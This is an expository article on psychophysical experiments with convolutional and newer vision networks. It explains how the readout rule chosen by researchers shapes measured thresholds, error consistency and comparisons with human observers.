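# Psychophysical tests of convolutional networks and the readouts they assume

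## Psychophysical experiments on networks and the step called readout

Psychophysics measures how responses depend on controlled changes in a stimulus. Its subjects are usually people or animals. For example, an experimenter dims a light or shrinks a letter until the observer can no longer report it reliably. Since the 2010s, researchers have run similar experiments on convolutional neural networks, a family of image-recognition programs that neuroscientists also use as models of the visual system. A person in such an experiment answers by pressing a button, but a network only outputs numbers, so researchers must choose a rule for turning those numbers into an answer such as "left" or "same". This rule is called the readout, and different readouts can give different results for the same network.

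### From an image to layers of activations

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the design of these networks to recordings from cats. Hubel and Wiesel made the recordings in the mid-twentieth century and found two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells respond to a bar of a particular orientation at a particular place, and complex cells tolerate small shifts in the bar's position. In 1980 Fukushima used this finding to build a program, the Neocognitron, which alternated layers modeled on the two cell types. Modern convolutional networks keep that alternation.

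The computation starts from the pixel values of an image and a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products to get one number. It repeats this at every position. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large numbers wherever a bright region borders a darker one to its right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. The program then sets negative results to zero (rectification), and the resulting grid is that filter's feature map. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small section of a map, which shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to the exact position of the edge.

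The next layer applies new filters to these maps, and later layers repeat the process, so their units depend on larger areas of the image and on more complex features. After several such layers, the network has fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer has one unit per category. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made the method famous in 2012, had a thousand final units because the ImageNet challenge had a thousand object categories.

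A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation is a single number. A layer's representation of an image is the pattern of activations that the image produces in that layer. Training sets the network's weights, and researchers usually freeze them for an experiment, so the same image always produces the same activations.

### How a psychophysical experiment works

In one test of visual acuity, the observer sees a Landolt C, a ring with a gap in it, and reports which way the gap points. The experimenter varies the size of the ring and plots accuracy against size. A curve of accuracy against stimulus strength, here size, is called a psychometric function. It is usually S-shaped, rising from chance to near-perfect accuracy. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which accuracy reaches a set level, such as 75% correct.

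*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on testing artificial agents with psychophysical experiments, explains that a threshold is more useful than an average score because it is in the units of the stimulus. An engineer who needs a system to resolve details of a given size can compare that size directly with the threshold, and researchers can place two very different observers on the same scale.

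The percentage correct that defines a threshold is a convention. *Flexibility in choosing decision policies in gathering discrete evidence over time*, in which observers told faces from cars, uses 82% correct because the fitted curve reaches that level at the value of one of its parameters, whatever its slope. Thresholds from different studies can be compared only after checking which level each study used.

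Most experiments use a forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed number of alternatives and cannot answer "I don't know". Asking "did you see it?" is simpler, but the threshold then depends partly on how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes, and a cautious observer wants more than a bold one. Forced choice removes that criterion from the measurement. A drawback, as *Are you sure?* (a study of visual detection) points out, is that observers can guess correctly. With two alternatives, a blind guess is right half the time, and experimenters need roughly twice as many trials to get a stable threshold.

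Accuracy is hard to compare across task formats, so psychophysicists often convert it to d′ (d-prime), the distance between the means of two response distributions in units of their standard deviation. If an internal quantity averages 5 when the target is absent and 6 when it is present, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, d′ is 1. In a yes/no task, psychophysicists can estimate d′ from behaviour by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to standard normal scores and subtracting the second from the first. A hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% give a d′ of about 1.

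In a two-interval forced choice, where the target appears in one of two presentations, the observer compares two noisy values. The difference between them has √2 times the standard deviation of either, so the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d′ = 1, this is 76%. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, define the threshold as the signal intensity at which d′ = 1, and the worked example below uses the same definition.

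### The two steps that a person supplies

Every experiment of this kind has the same chain:

stimulus → representation → readout → response

With a human observer, the experimenter controls the stimulus and records the response. A person told to press the left key if the gap points left turns activity in the visual system into a key press by some rule the experimenter doesn't know. *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* (2013) starts its mathematics from this idea, treating the animal's percept on each trial as an unknown function of the activity of its sensory neurons. Experimenters can measure how that activity varies together with the animal's choices, and these data limit what the function can be. Further recordings can therefore show that neuroscientists are wrong about an animal's readout.

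A frozen layer in the middle of a network has no built-in function that turns its activations into an answer to the experimenter's question. Training shaped the remaining layers to produce one of a thousand category names, so they contain no rule for deciding which of two gratings has more contrast. A researcher who wants that decision from the fifth layer's activations has to write the rule, and there is no true rule that the researcher's could fail to match.

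A readout can be untrained or trained. An untrained readout has no fitted weights, such as the distance between the activation patterns that two images produce. A trained readout (also "decoder" or "probe") is a classifier or regression that learns from example activations while the network stays frozen. Either counts as a fixed readout if the experimenter holds it constant across all conditions. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, recommend limited training, in which a simple linear classifier from the upper layers of the frozen network to the task's response categories is fitted on as little data as possible. They recommend this because almost any network would perform the task perfectly with enough retraining, and researchers would then learn nothing about the original network from the result.

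Calculating d′ also requires variation in the responses, but a frozen network gives the same output every time it receives the same image. The variation has to come from the images (random pixel noise, or many different photographs) or from noise that the experimenter adds to the activations or to the final choice. A threshold for a network layer therefore depends on which noise the experimenter uses as well as which readout.

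### One representation, three thresholds

How much can the choice matter? Two units are enough to show it.

Let c be the strength of the stimulus, for instance the contrast of a faint pattern. When the pattern appears, the mean activation of one unit rises by c and the mean of the other does not change, so the mean difference between "pattern" and "no pattern" is (c, 0). The two units have independent noise. The unit that responds to the pattern (the quiet unit) has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other (the noisy unit) has a standard deviation of 1.

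A linear readout multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. With weight w₁ on the quiet unit and w₂ on the noisy one, the mean of this sum shifts by w₁c when the pattern appears. Independent variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(0.01w₁² + w₂²). Dividing the shift by the spread gives

d′ = w₁c / √(0.01w₁² + w₂²)

Now try three sets of weights.

| Readout | Weights | d′ | Threshold (d′ = 1) | Correct at c = 0.1 | Correct at c = 1 |
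|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet unit only | (1, 0) | 10c | c = 0.1 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | about 0.995c | c ≈ 1.0 | 53% | 76% |
| Noisy unit only | (0, 1) | 0 | none | 50% | 50% |

The percentages are for a two-interval forced choice. Every row uses the same representation. A researcher who weights only the quiet unit reports a sensitive system, one who averages the units reports a system ten times less sensitive, and one who looks only at the noisy unit reports a system that cannot detect the pattern at any contrast.

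The choice of readout can also reverse a comparison with people. If human observers had a threshold of 0.3 on this task, the network would do better than them under the quiet-unit readout and worse under equal weights.

The choice of readout can affect comparisons between conditions as well as absolute thresholds. Holding the readout fixed prevents it from shifting between conditions, but the measured effect can still depend on which readout the researcher picked. If a change to the images doubles the noise in both units, both finite thresholds double, and either readout leads to the same conclusion about the change. But if the change doubles the noise only in the noisy unit, the quiet-unit threshold stays at 0.1 while the equal-weight threshold rises from about 1 to about 2. A researcher who reads out only the quiet unit would then find no effect, while one who weights the units equally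 would find a large one.

No linear rule can do better here than the one in the quiet-unit row. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (Hendler, Segev and Shamir, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the optimal weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the vector of mean differences. For the two units this comes to (100c, 0), so the noisy unit gets no weight. A weight of 0.1 on the noisy unit, with 1 on the quiet one, raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.14, and a decoder fitted to a limited number of trials could easily make a weighting error of that size.

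The gap can be wider in larger populations than in this simple two-unit example. Hendler and colleagues model a population of neurons that differ in selectivity and whose noise is correlated. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1, a readout with equal weights never performs better than ten independent neurons would, however many neurons it includes. With optimal weights, the squared signal-to-noise ratio (which they define as half of d′ squared) grows in proportion to the number of neurons. This advantage requires finely tuned weights. If large random errors are added to the optimal weights, performance also levels off and can fall below that of equal weights.

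Recordings from real neurons show the same dependence. In *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, Adibi, McDonald and colleagues (2014) recorded from the part of the rat's cortex that receives input from the whiskers, while applying vibrations of twelve amplitudes from 0 to 33 micrometres. They read out the same spike counts in several ways. For some groups of neurons, equal weights separated the amplitudes better than the single best neuron did; for others, the best neuron was better. In groups of eight, weights optimized for each pair of amplitudes improved the discrimination index by 96.8% over equal weights. The rats were under anaesthesia throughout, so they made no choices. Each "discrimination performance" therefore measures the neurons together with a rule the researchers applied afterwards, as in tests of a frozen network layer.

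### Present, extractable, used

Much of the confusion about such results goes away if we separate three questions: whether the information is present in the representation, whether a simple rule can extract it, and whether the system uses it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define each formally. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reach nearly the same division by reviewing how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation".

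Information about a stimulus property is present in a network's activations if they depend statistically on that property, meaning that the mutual information between the two is above zero. This definition does not involve a readout. Su and Zhang use an example to show how weak the requirement is. Suppose the property M is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the representation is M². The representation depends on M, but squaring removes the sign, so positive and negative values of M are equally likely given any activation, and the best guess at M under squared error is always zero. No readout, however complex, can get the mean squared error below 1, which is the error one would get by ignoring the representation.

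Whether a rule can extract the information depends on which rules one allows and how much error one tolerates. The standard choice is a linear rule, because a single further stage of neurons could compute it. Baker and colleagues use the retina as the classic case of information that is present but badly formatted. The retina's output contains what is needed to identify an object, but a linear rule cannot extract the identity until the visual system has processed that output through several more stages. They also doubt that linearity is the right restriction. It may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and also too permissive, because it allows a weighted sum over a whole population when real neurons connect to only a few others.

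This distinction affects how to interpret differences between layers. Each layer of an ordinary feedforward network computes its activations from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the image than that layer did. If a linear readout gives a lower threshold at layer five than at layer two, the extra layers have put the information into a format that the readout can use more easily. Later layers can also make information harder to decode linearly. Baker and colleagues report that in a network trained only to categorize objects, a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input or the output.

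Whether a system uses a property is a causal question. Su and Zhang say that a system uses a property if changing that property, while holding everything else fixed, changes the distribution of the system's outputs. Their counterexample resembles the two units above. One unit of a representation holds M, another holds an unrelated number Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A decoder recovers M perfectly, but M has no effect on the classifier's output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing.

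In practice, too, decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to which information a system uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the objects. Vision transformers provide a cleaner demonstration. These newer networks divide an image into patches and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens did change the answer, although probes found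 little information about the count in them.

If a readout succeeds on images it was not fitted to, the representation contains the information. A failed readout is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because Su and Zhang note that the readout may instead be too weak or the sample too small. In their own audit of a benchmark on the intentions of drones, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the correlation of 0.08 between the readout's predictions and the drone's radial velocity is not a clear negative.

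### How the practice reached neural networks

Researchers were already testing hierarchical models of vision on the same images as human subjects before deep learning became dominant. Lindsay describes how researchers compared HMAX, a descendant of the Neocognitron, with people on rapid categorization and found that it matched roughly the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of visual processing. Machine learning adopted the practice later. When Ritter, Barrett and colleagues proposed borrowing experiments from cognitive psychology in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they knew of only two earlier machine learning studies that had used psychophysics-like experiments to understand image-processing models, one from 2009 and one from 2015.

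*PsyPhy* (2016) adapted forced-choice procedures to recognition models, starting from the view of an object that gives a model's strongest correct response and then degrading it step by step. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018), Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues argued that robot builders should use the performance curves from such tests as well as benchmark averages, because an average hides the conditions under which a model fails. They also remarked that when networks mishandle objects of unknown classes, the fault may lie in the read-out layer that makes the decision rather than in the features. The practice has since spread beyond convolutional networks. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) varies the visual properties of graphics in controlled steps and fits a classical psychophysical law to GPT-5.5's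 numerical answers.

In 2018, Leibo and colleagues objected that recent studies applying ideas from psychology to convolutional networks were "limited by assumptions about how information can be read out and used in behavior". Most of these networks were trained by supervised learning (on labelled examples). Leibo and colleagues instead tested complete agents, which look at a screen and choose their own responses.

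They stated the complaint in one sentence and did not demonstrate it. The two-unit example shows that it can be right in principle, since changing only the weights moved a threshold by a factor of ten and then removed it. How often it is right in practice depends on the experiment. An arbitrary choice of readout does little harm if the aim is only to test whether information is present, because one working readout is enough. It is a much more serious problem when a study reports a threshold for the network and compares it with a human one, unless there is a stated reason for choosing that readout over another.

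## Experiments that use the network's own category answers

A network trained to name objects has a built-in readout, which normally takes the category whose final unit has the highest activation as the network's answer. In the simplest psychophysical experiment on a network, the experimenter degrades images step by step and plots a psychometric function from these answers, without fitting a new readout. This partly meets the objection that researchers choose readouts arbitrarily, because the readout's weights come from the network's own training. But researchers still make several choices when they turn the final layer's activations into a reported response, and some of these choices change the result.

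### Starting from the view a network prefers

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer built *PsyPhy* to run such tests on five networks that had learned the thousand ImageNet categories: AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. People recognize an object best from certain views, but a network's best view may differ from theirs, so the program searches for the network's preferred view before degrading any images. It passes each candidate image through the network and takes the highest softmax score. (Softmax converts the final activations into positive numbers that add up to 1.) If the top category is wrong, the program makes the score negative, so a picture of a teapot that gets 0.8 for "vase" scores −0.8. The candidate with the highest result is the preferred view.

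The candidate photographs were ImageNet training images. For the rendered candidates, the program drew 40 three-dimensional objects, each at 100,000 random rotations and sizes. It then degraded each preferred photograph in 200 steps of blur, occlusion, noise, brightness, contrast or sharpness, and rotated or resized the rendered objects. A trial counted as correct if the right category had the highest of the thousand scores. Accuracy over all categories at one step is one point on an item-response curve, in the framework's terms.

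The same networks also did a two-choice task with a different readout. The program compared the final feature layer's activations for the degraded image with those for two undegraded images, and chose the image with the higher correlation. Rotating an object lowered accuracy only moderately in this task, but accuracy in the thousand-choice task fell below 20% at some angles. Evidently, a rotated object could still produce activations close to those of its preferred view when the network named it wrongly. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the readout, because chance accuracy is 50% in the two-choice task and 0.1% in the thousand-choice task.

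The curves showed that when an object shrank to 20% of its original size, two-choice accuracy fell to about 60% or lower in all five networks, although the object's structure was still clearly visible. In the thousand-choice task, raising the contrast of photographs quickly hurt accuracy, while lowering contrast did little harm until it was very low. The five networks had similar curves. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer attribute this to the networks' shared training images, but they did not vary those images to check.

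They also tested whether internal noise changes the curves, by setting a random half of the units in two late layers of AlexNet to zero. Five such runs produced curves of similar shape, but in over half the cases the largest gap between two runs was more than 10 percentage points. Small differences between networks on these curves therefore mean little.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-four participants saw each sample image for 50 ms and did five trials per transformation, all at a single level of degradation. People and networks performed even roughly alike in only two of eleven experiments, and people usually did better. But in the category task, people chose among three options while the networks chose among a thousand, which heavily favours people. The low-contrast result is more convincing because people did worse than the networks despite the easier format.

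To study how similar two objects look, which category answers do not measure, RichardWebster, Dulay and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical-Score*, blended blurred grey images of two objects into a seven-step sequence. Observers saw two pairs of images from the sequence and chose the pair that was more alike. A statistical fit to many such choices places the seven steps on a perceptual scale, and the scale's skewness shows whether most of the perceived change happens near one object or the other. A model's Psychophysical-Score is the rank correlation between its skewness values and people's. The human values came from 2,390 online workers, who gave about 2.7 million responses to blends from 1,450 pairs of categories. Among twelve models, those with higher scores also tended to do better on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with neural recordings from monkeys. The fit pooled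 all the workers' responses, so the score compares a model with their average and not with any one observer.

### Sixteen answers for people and networks

A fairer comparison gives people and networks the same options. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) introduced a procedure with sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each trial shows a fixation square for 300 ms, the image for 200 ms and a noise mask for 200 ms. The participant then has 1,500 ms to click on one of sixteen icons in a four-by-four grid. The mask is meant to limit feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones, because the networks tested have no feedback connections.

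Some descriptions also give 300 ms for the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used the procedure to set an object's shape against its texture, gives this figure in its main text. Its appendix gives 200 ms, and only that figure is consistent with the paper's total trial time of 2,200 ms.

The networks still produce a thousand scores, which experimenters must convert into scores for sixteen categories. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to assign ImageNet classes to the everyday categories. They added up the scores within each category and took the category with the highest sum as the network's decision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, averaged the scores instead and called this rule optimal.

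The two rules can disagree, so even a network's "own" answer depends on a rule that its training did not supply. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.004 to each of 100 dog breeds and 0.15 to each of two kinds of elephant. The sums are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for elephant, so the first rule gives "dog". The averages are 0.004 and 0.15, so the second gives "elephant". Averaging removes the advantage a category gets from covering many classes, which makes sense if the experiment shows all sixteen categories equally often.

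With the summing rule, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues compared people with three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on twelve kinds of image manipulation, using 82,880 human trials. People and networks were similarly accurate when only the colours changed. People did slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on images with blur, rotation or random pixel noise. As the images got worse, the networks' answers also became concentrated in a few categories, while people kept using all sixteen about equally. ResNet-152 classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as a bottle. Drawing the answer at random in proportion to the scores, instead of always taking the highest, spreads the answers out, but Geirhos and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy dramatically.

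A network can fail under noise even when the images still contain the information it needs. In a second experiment, the researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images, with sixteen output units instead of a thousand. A network trained on uniform noise beat people on uniform noise, with over 70% correct. The noisy images must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and this architecture can extract it. However, networks trained on every distortion but one reached only 11 to 14% on the one left out, where guessing gives 6.25%.

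Training from scratch changed every layer, so the improvement could come from better features, a better final readout or both. The result therefore leaves open whether a network that has never seen such noise keeps the information in its activations. To find out, a researcher would have to freeze such a network and fit a new decoder to its activations.

### Agreement on individual images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. To detect this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann score every response as correct or incorrect and count the images on which two observers match, either both right or both wrong. Some matches happen by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share of matches is

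expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%. Two observers with these accuracies would match on 52% of the images if their errors were independent. If they instead matched on 70%, κ would be 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. It could not reach 1, because on at least 21% of all images the better observer must be right and the other wrong. That caps the matches at 79% and κ at about 0.56. A low κ can therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy.

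The gap between people and networks was much larger than this cap can explain. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, which has feedback loops and was designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. AlexNet, by then eight years old, agreed with people slightly more than either network did (0.080). Across sixteen standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree more with people on silhouettes, but not on the shape–texture images or on line drawings.

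Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies. This is a fair reading if "strategy" covers everything from the image to the answer. But the measure cannot show where the difference arises, because two systems with identical representations and different final weights could also fail on different images. Some of the high agreement between networks may also have little to do with their architecture, since they all learned the same labels from the same photographs and their scores went through the same averaging rule.

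### Crowding

People often fail to recognize an object at the edge of vision when other objects stand close to it, even if nothing covers it. Vision researchers call this crowding and the neighbouring objects flankers. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) tested for crowding in small networks with three rounds of convolution and pooling and one fully connected layer. The networks learned to recognize five handwritten digits (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), each alone on a black background. The researchers then tested them on images where the target digit had flankers, which were odd digits, printed letters or handwritten characters from other alphabets.

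Flankers lowered accuracy, and two lowered it at least as much as one. Close flankers lowered it more than distant ones, which Volokitin and colleagues attribute mainly to pooling, which merges signals from neighbouring positions. They also report that flankers more similar to the targets lowered accuracy more. Odd digits did lower it slightly more than foreign characters, but printed letters lowered it most, even though they looked least like the target digits. The printed letters had about twice as many white pixels, so the number of white pixels may matter more than similarity.

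A second type of network sampled the centre of the image more finely than the edges, as the human eye does. It could recognize a central digit among flankers, or even in the middle of a photograph, as long as the researchers did not equalize the brightness of its coarse and fine inputs. The comparison with the ordinary networks is uneven because the program shrank their images from 1,920 pixels to 60, which would make a 120-pixel digit only about four pixels wide.

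In *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019), Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi objected that such small networks may not behave like successful ones, and that the method differed from most human studies. They trained VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and a variant of AlexNet on eight letters and two kinds of background scene. During training, the letter always appeared alone, halfway between the centre and the left edge. At test, one or two flanking letters appeared 25 to 45 pixels from the target, in positions all around it.

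The AlexNet variant recognized 97% of isolated letters but no more than 35% with a single flanker. Its accuracy hardly improved as the flanker moved farther from the letter, and by extrapolation the flanker's effect would disappear only at 218 pixels, nearly the full width of the image. DenseNet-121 was far less impaired by one flanker. With two, its accuracy had still not recovered at the largest distance tested, whereas people's accuracy recovers at about 29 pixels in the equivalent arrangement.

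In people, white flankers crowd a black letter less than black flankers do, but the networks showed no consistent effect of this kind. The flanker nearer the centre of the image interfered more than the outer one in the networks, whereas the outer one interferes more in people. In the networks, as in people, flankers on the line between the target and the centre interfered more than those above or below it.

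People in these experiments know which letter to report. A network gets no such instruction, so it might report a flanker instead of the target. Lonnqvist and colleagues checked the errors of DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 and found that the networks reported the flanker barely more often than any other wrong letter. Training at one position had apparently been enough for them to learn which letter to report. People, by contrast, often report a flanker.

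It is less clear where the networks lose the target. Pooling may mix the letters irreversibly, or the final layer, trained only on isolated letters, may give weight to activations that the flankers produce. When Volokitin and colleagues included flankers in the training images, their networks recognized flanked digits better than isolated ones at the trained spacing. At twice that spacing, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits. These networks can evidently preserve a digit's identity despite flankers, at least in arrangements they were trained on, so the original failures are weak evidence that crowding destroys the information.

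Another difficulty is that the digit networks could answer only with even digits, so they could not report a 3 next to the target. In the letter experiment, the flankers S and H also had no output unit, and they produced the most erratic results. At some angles, a distant S or H impaired recognition more than a near one. A person can ignore an unfamiliar symbol or say that it is unfamiliar.

### Blurring the input and training on human choices

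Two papers from 2026 show how much scores of this kind can change without any new insight into what a network represents. Both use model-vs-human, a benchmark that extends the sixteen-category experiments to seventeen sets of images. They mainly test models newer than convolutional networks.

Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier, held the record for error consistency with people. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) therefore removed fine detail from the input of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer that was trained on captioned images and does not generate any. This model classifies an image by choosing whichever of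 the sixteen category names has activations closest to the image's.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

OpenCLIP's weights were the same in all three rows. Most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested, including convolutional networks, also agreed more with people after some blurring. They attribute the gain to the human eye and early visual system, which pass on little fine detail from an image shown for 200 ms. A filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked about as well as the best blur (0.365).

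Some of the gain may come from accuracy alone, since blurring lowered the model's accuracy to the human level and κ is easier to raise when accuracies match. An observer who never errs always has a κ of 0 with people, because their agreement is exactly what chance predicts. But matching accuracy does not guarantee a high κ. Imagen was already within a point of human accuracy and reached only 0.31. A more serious concern is that the researchers found the best amount of blur using the same benchmark on which they report the score.

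*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) fine-tuned four vision-language models, either on the choices people had made in model-vs-human or on the correct labels, and tested them on other data. The main measure was negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gives high probability to the options people picked. On image types held out from training, the models trained on human choices predicted people's choices better in nearly every comparison. On ImageNet16H, a separate experiment with other images and participants, the models trained on correct labels did better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. Some of the effect of training on human choices did transfer, since when a person made an error, the models trained this way picked the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often.

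Hou also tested OpenCLIP with and without the blur that Wolff and colleagues had found best. On ImageNet16H, the version without blur beat the human-trained models in 29 of 36 comparisons and lost none, while the blurred version lost all 36. Hou's measure differs from error consistency, so this does not refute Wolff and colleagues' result, but it suggests that the best blur depends on the experiment.

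The way scores are converted to probabilities can change which model looks more human. Before any fine-tuning, Hou compared Qwen3.5-4B with Intern-Decision-4B, a version with extra training in choosing among fixed options. With the raw scores, Intern predicted people's choices on ImageNet16H worse than Qwen. Hou then divided each model's scores by a constant, fitted to human responses from model-vs-human, before converting them to probabilities. This changes only how confident the scores look, not their order, yet Intern now predicted people's choices better than Qwen. It still did better when Hou removed the visual input, so part of its advantage came from a general tendency to favor some answers over others, regardless of the image.

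## Experiments that compare distances between internal activations

A network can give two very different pictures the same label, such as "teapot", so researchers who study similarity usually ignore the label and calculate the distance between the activation patterns that two images produce in one layer. They treat a shorter distance as a judgement that the images look more alike. In a forced choice, they take the network's choice to be the image whose activations are closest to those of a reference image. *PsyPhy* used a similar rule based on correlations.

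If unit i has activation aᵢ for one image and bᵢ for the other, the three common distances are

Euclidean = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

L1 = Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

cosine = 1 − Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Different distance measures can disagree about which of two images is more like a reference image. Suppose a layer has four units and the reference image gives each an activation of 2.

| Image | Activations | L1 distance | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
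|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 2, 2, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Q | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

P is closer to the reference by L1 distance, but Q is closer by Euclidean distance, because squaring gives more weight to P's one large difference than to Q's several small ones. Cosine distance compares only the proportions between units, which are the same in Q and the reference, so the cosine distance between them is zero.

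### Noise, context and contrast

Dekel (2017), in *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, tested whether noise that people notice easily also causes large changes in a network's activations. The human data were thresholds for 1,080 partly overlapping images. Each threshold was the noise level at which people could tell the noisy image from two clean copies 75% of the time.

For the networks, Dekel added noise to each image at levels from −40 to 25 decibels, averaged each unit's activation over ten or more random noise patterns at each level, and took the absolute difference between that average and the unit's activation for the clean image. Averaging these differences within each layer, then across layers and noise levels, gave one number per image. The test is whether images with a large average change have low human thresholds, because this number is not itself a threshold.

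The average change in VGG-19's activations explained 60% of the variance in human thresholds, against a ceiling of about 84% set by agreement between people. Image contrast explained 27%, and a detailed model of human vision with dozens of measured parameters also reached 60%. Middle layers predicted thresholds best. Scrambling VGG-19's weights within each layer cut its explained variance to 18%, so its learned weights matter. But CaffeNet already reached 46% after a single training step, when it could not recognize anything, and 59% when fully trained.

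For effects of context, Dekel switched to another untrained readout, which measures how many bits of information a single unit's activation gives about the correct answer, averaged over all units. Dekel tested crowding with letters and a task in which people find the arrangement of a few diagonal lines harder to judge when the line at the centre of the display is horizontal. In both tasks, the average information per unit was lower in the conditions that people find harder, across hundreds of combinations of network, size and position. In a third task, people locate a line more easily when the surrounding lines form a shape with it. The networks matched the human order of difficulty for four of six comparison layouts and consistently failed to do so for the other two.

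Another test used striped patterns (gratings). People are most sensitive to stripes of intermediate width at low contrast, but at high contrast all widths look about equally strong. Dekel calculated the mean absolute change in activation between a plain grey image and gratings of each width and contrast, and found a similar pattern in VGG-19's final layers. To compare this with human data, Dekel found the contrast that produced a fixed level of change at each stripe width. The resulting curves explained 94% of the variance in one person's settings. The first convolutional layer explained 96%, so this match is no evidence that later layers correct for contrast as people do. Dekel also had to choose how stripe widths in the image correspond to widths on the human retina, and did so by lining up the minima of the network's curve and the human one.

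### Illusions as comparisons of distances

If the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face are turned upside down, the face looks grotesque when upright but almost normal when the whole picture is inverted. This is the Thatcher effect. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, restated it as a claim about distances: the normal and altered faces should lie farther apart when both are upright than when both are inverted. Their index is

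(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

A positive value matches human perception. Comparing raw pixels gives exactly zero, because turning both pictures over moves the differences without changing them.

Jacob and colleagues built similar indices for other effects and calculated them in every layer of VGG-16, mostly with the images from the original experiments. They used Euclidean distance and counted a network as showing an effect only if the effect appeared in the last fully connected layer. They also tested a copy of VGG-16 with random weights to see what the architecture produces without training. The table gives their conclusions about the effects they tested with distances. The five trained networks are VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

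| Effect in people or monkeys | Random VGG-16 | Networks trained on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Thatcher effect | No | GoogLeNet only |
| Left–right mirror images look more alike than up–down ones | No | All five |
| Differences in length depend on relative change (Weber's law) | No | All five |
| Two parts that grow or shrink together look more alike than parts that change in opposite directions | Yes | All five |
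| Overall shape stands out more than the small shapes that form it | Yes | None |
| A difference in 3D structure stands out more than the same difference in flat lines | No | None |
| Partly hidden objects look like the complete ones | No | None |
| An object cut at a natural joint looks more like the original than one cut elsewhere | No | None |
| Patterns look more alike when they bend with the surface under them | No | None |

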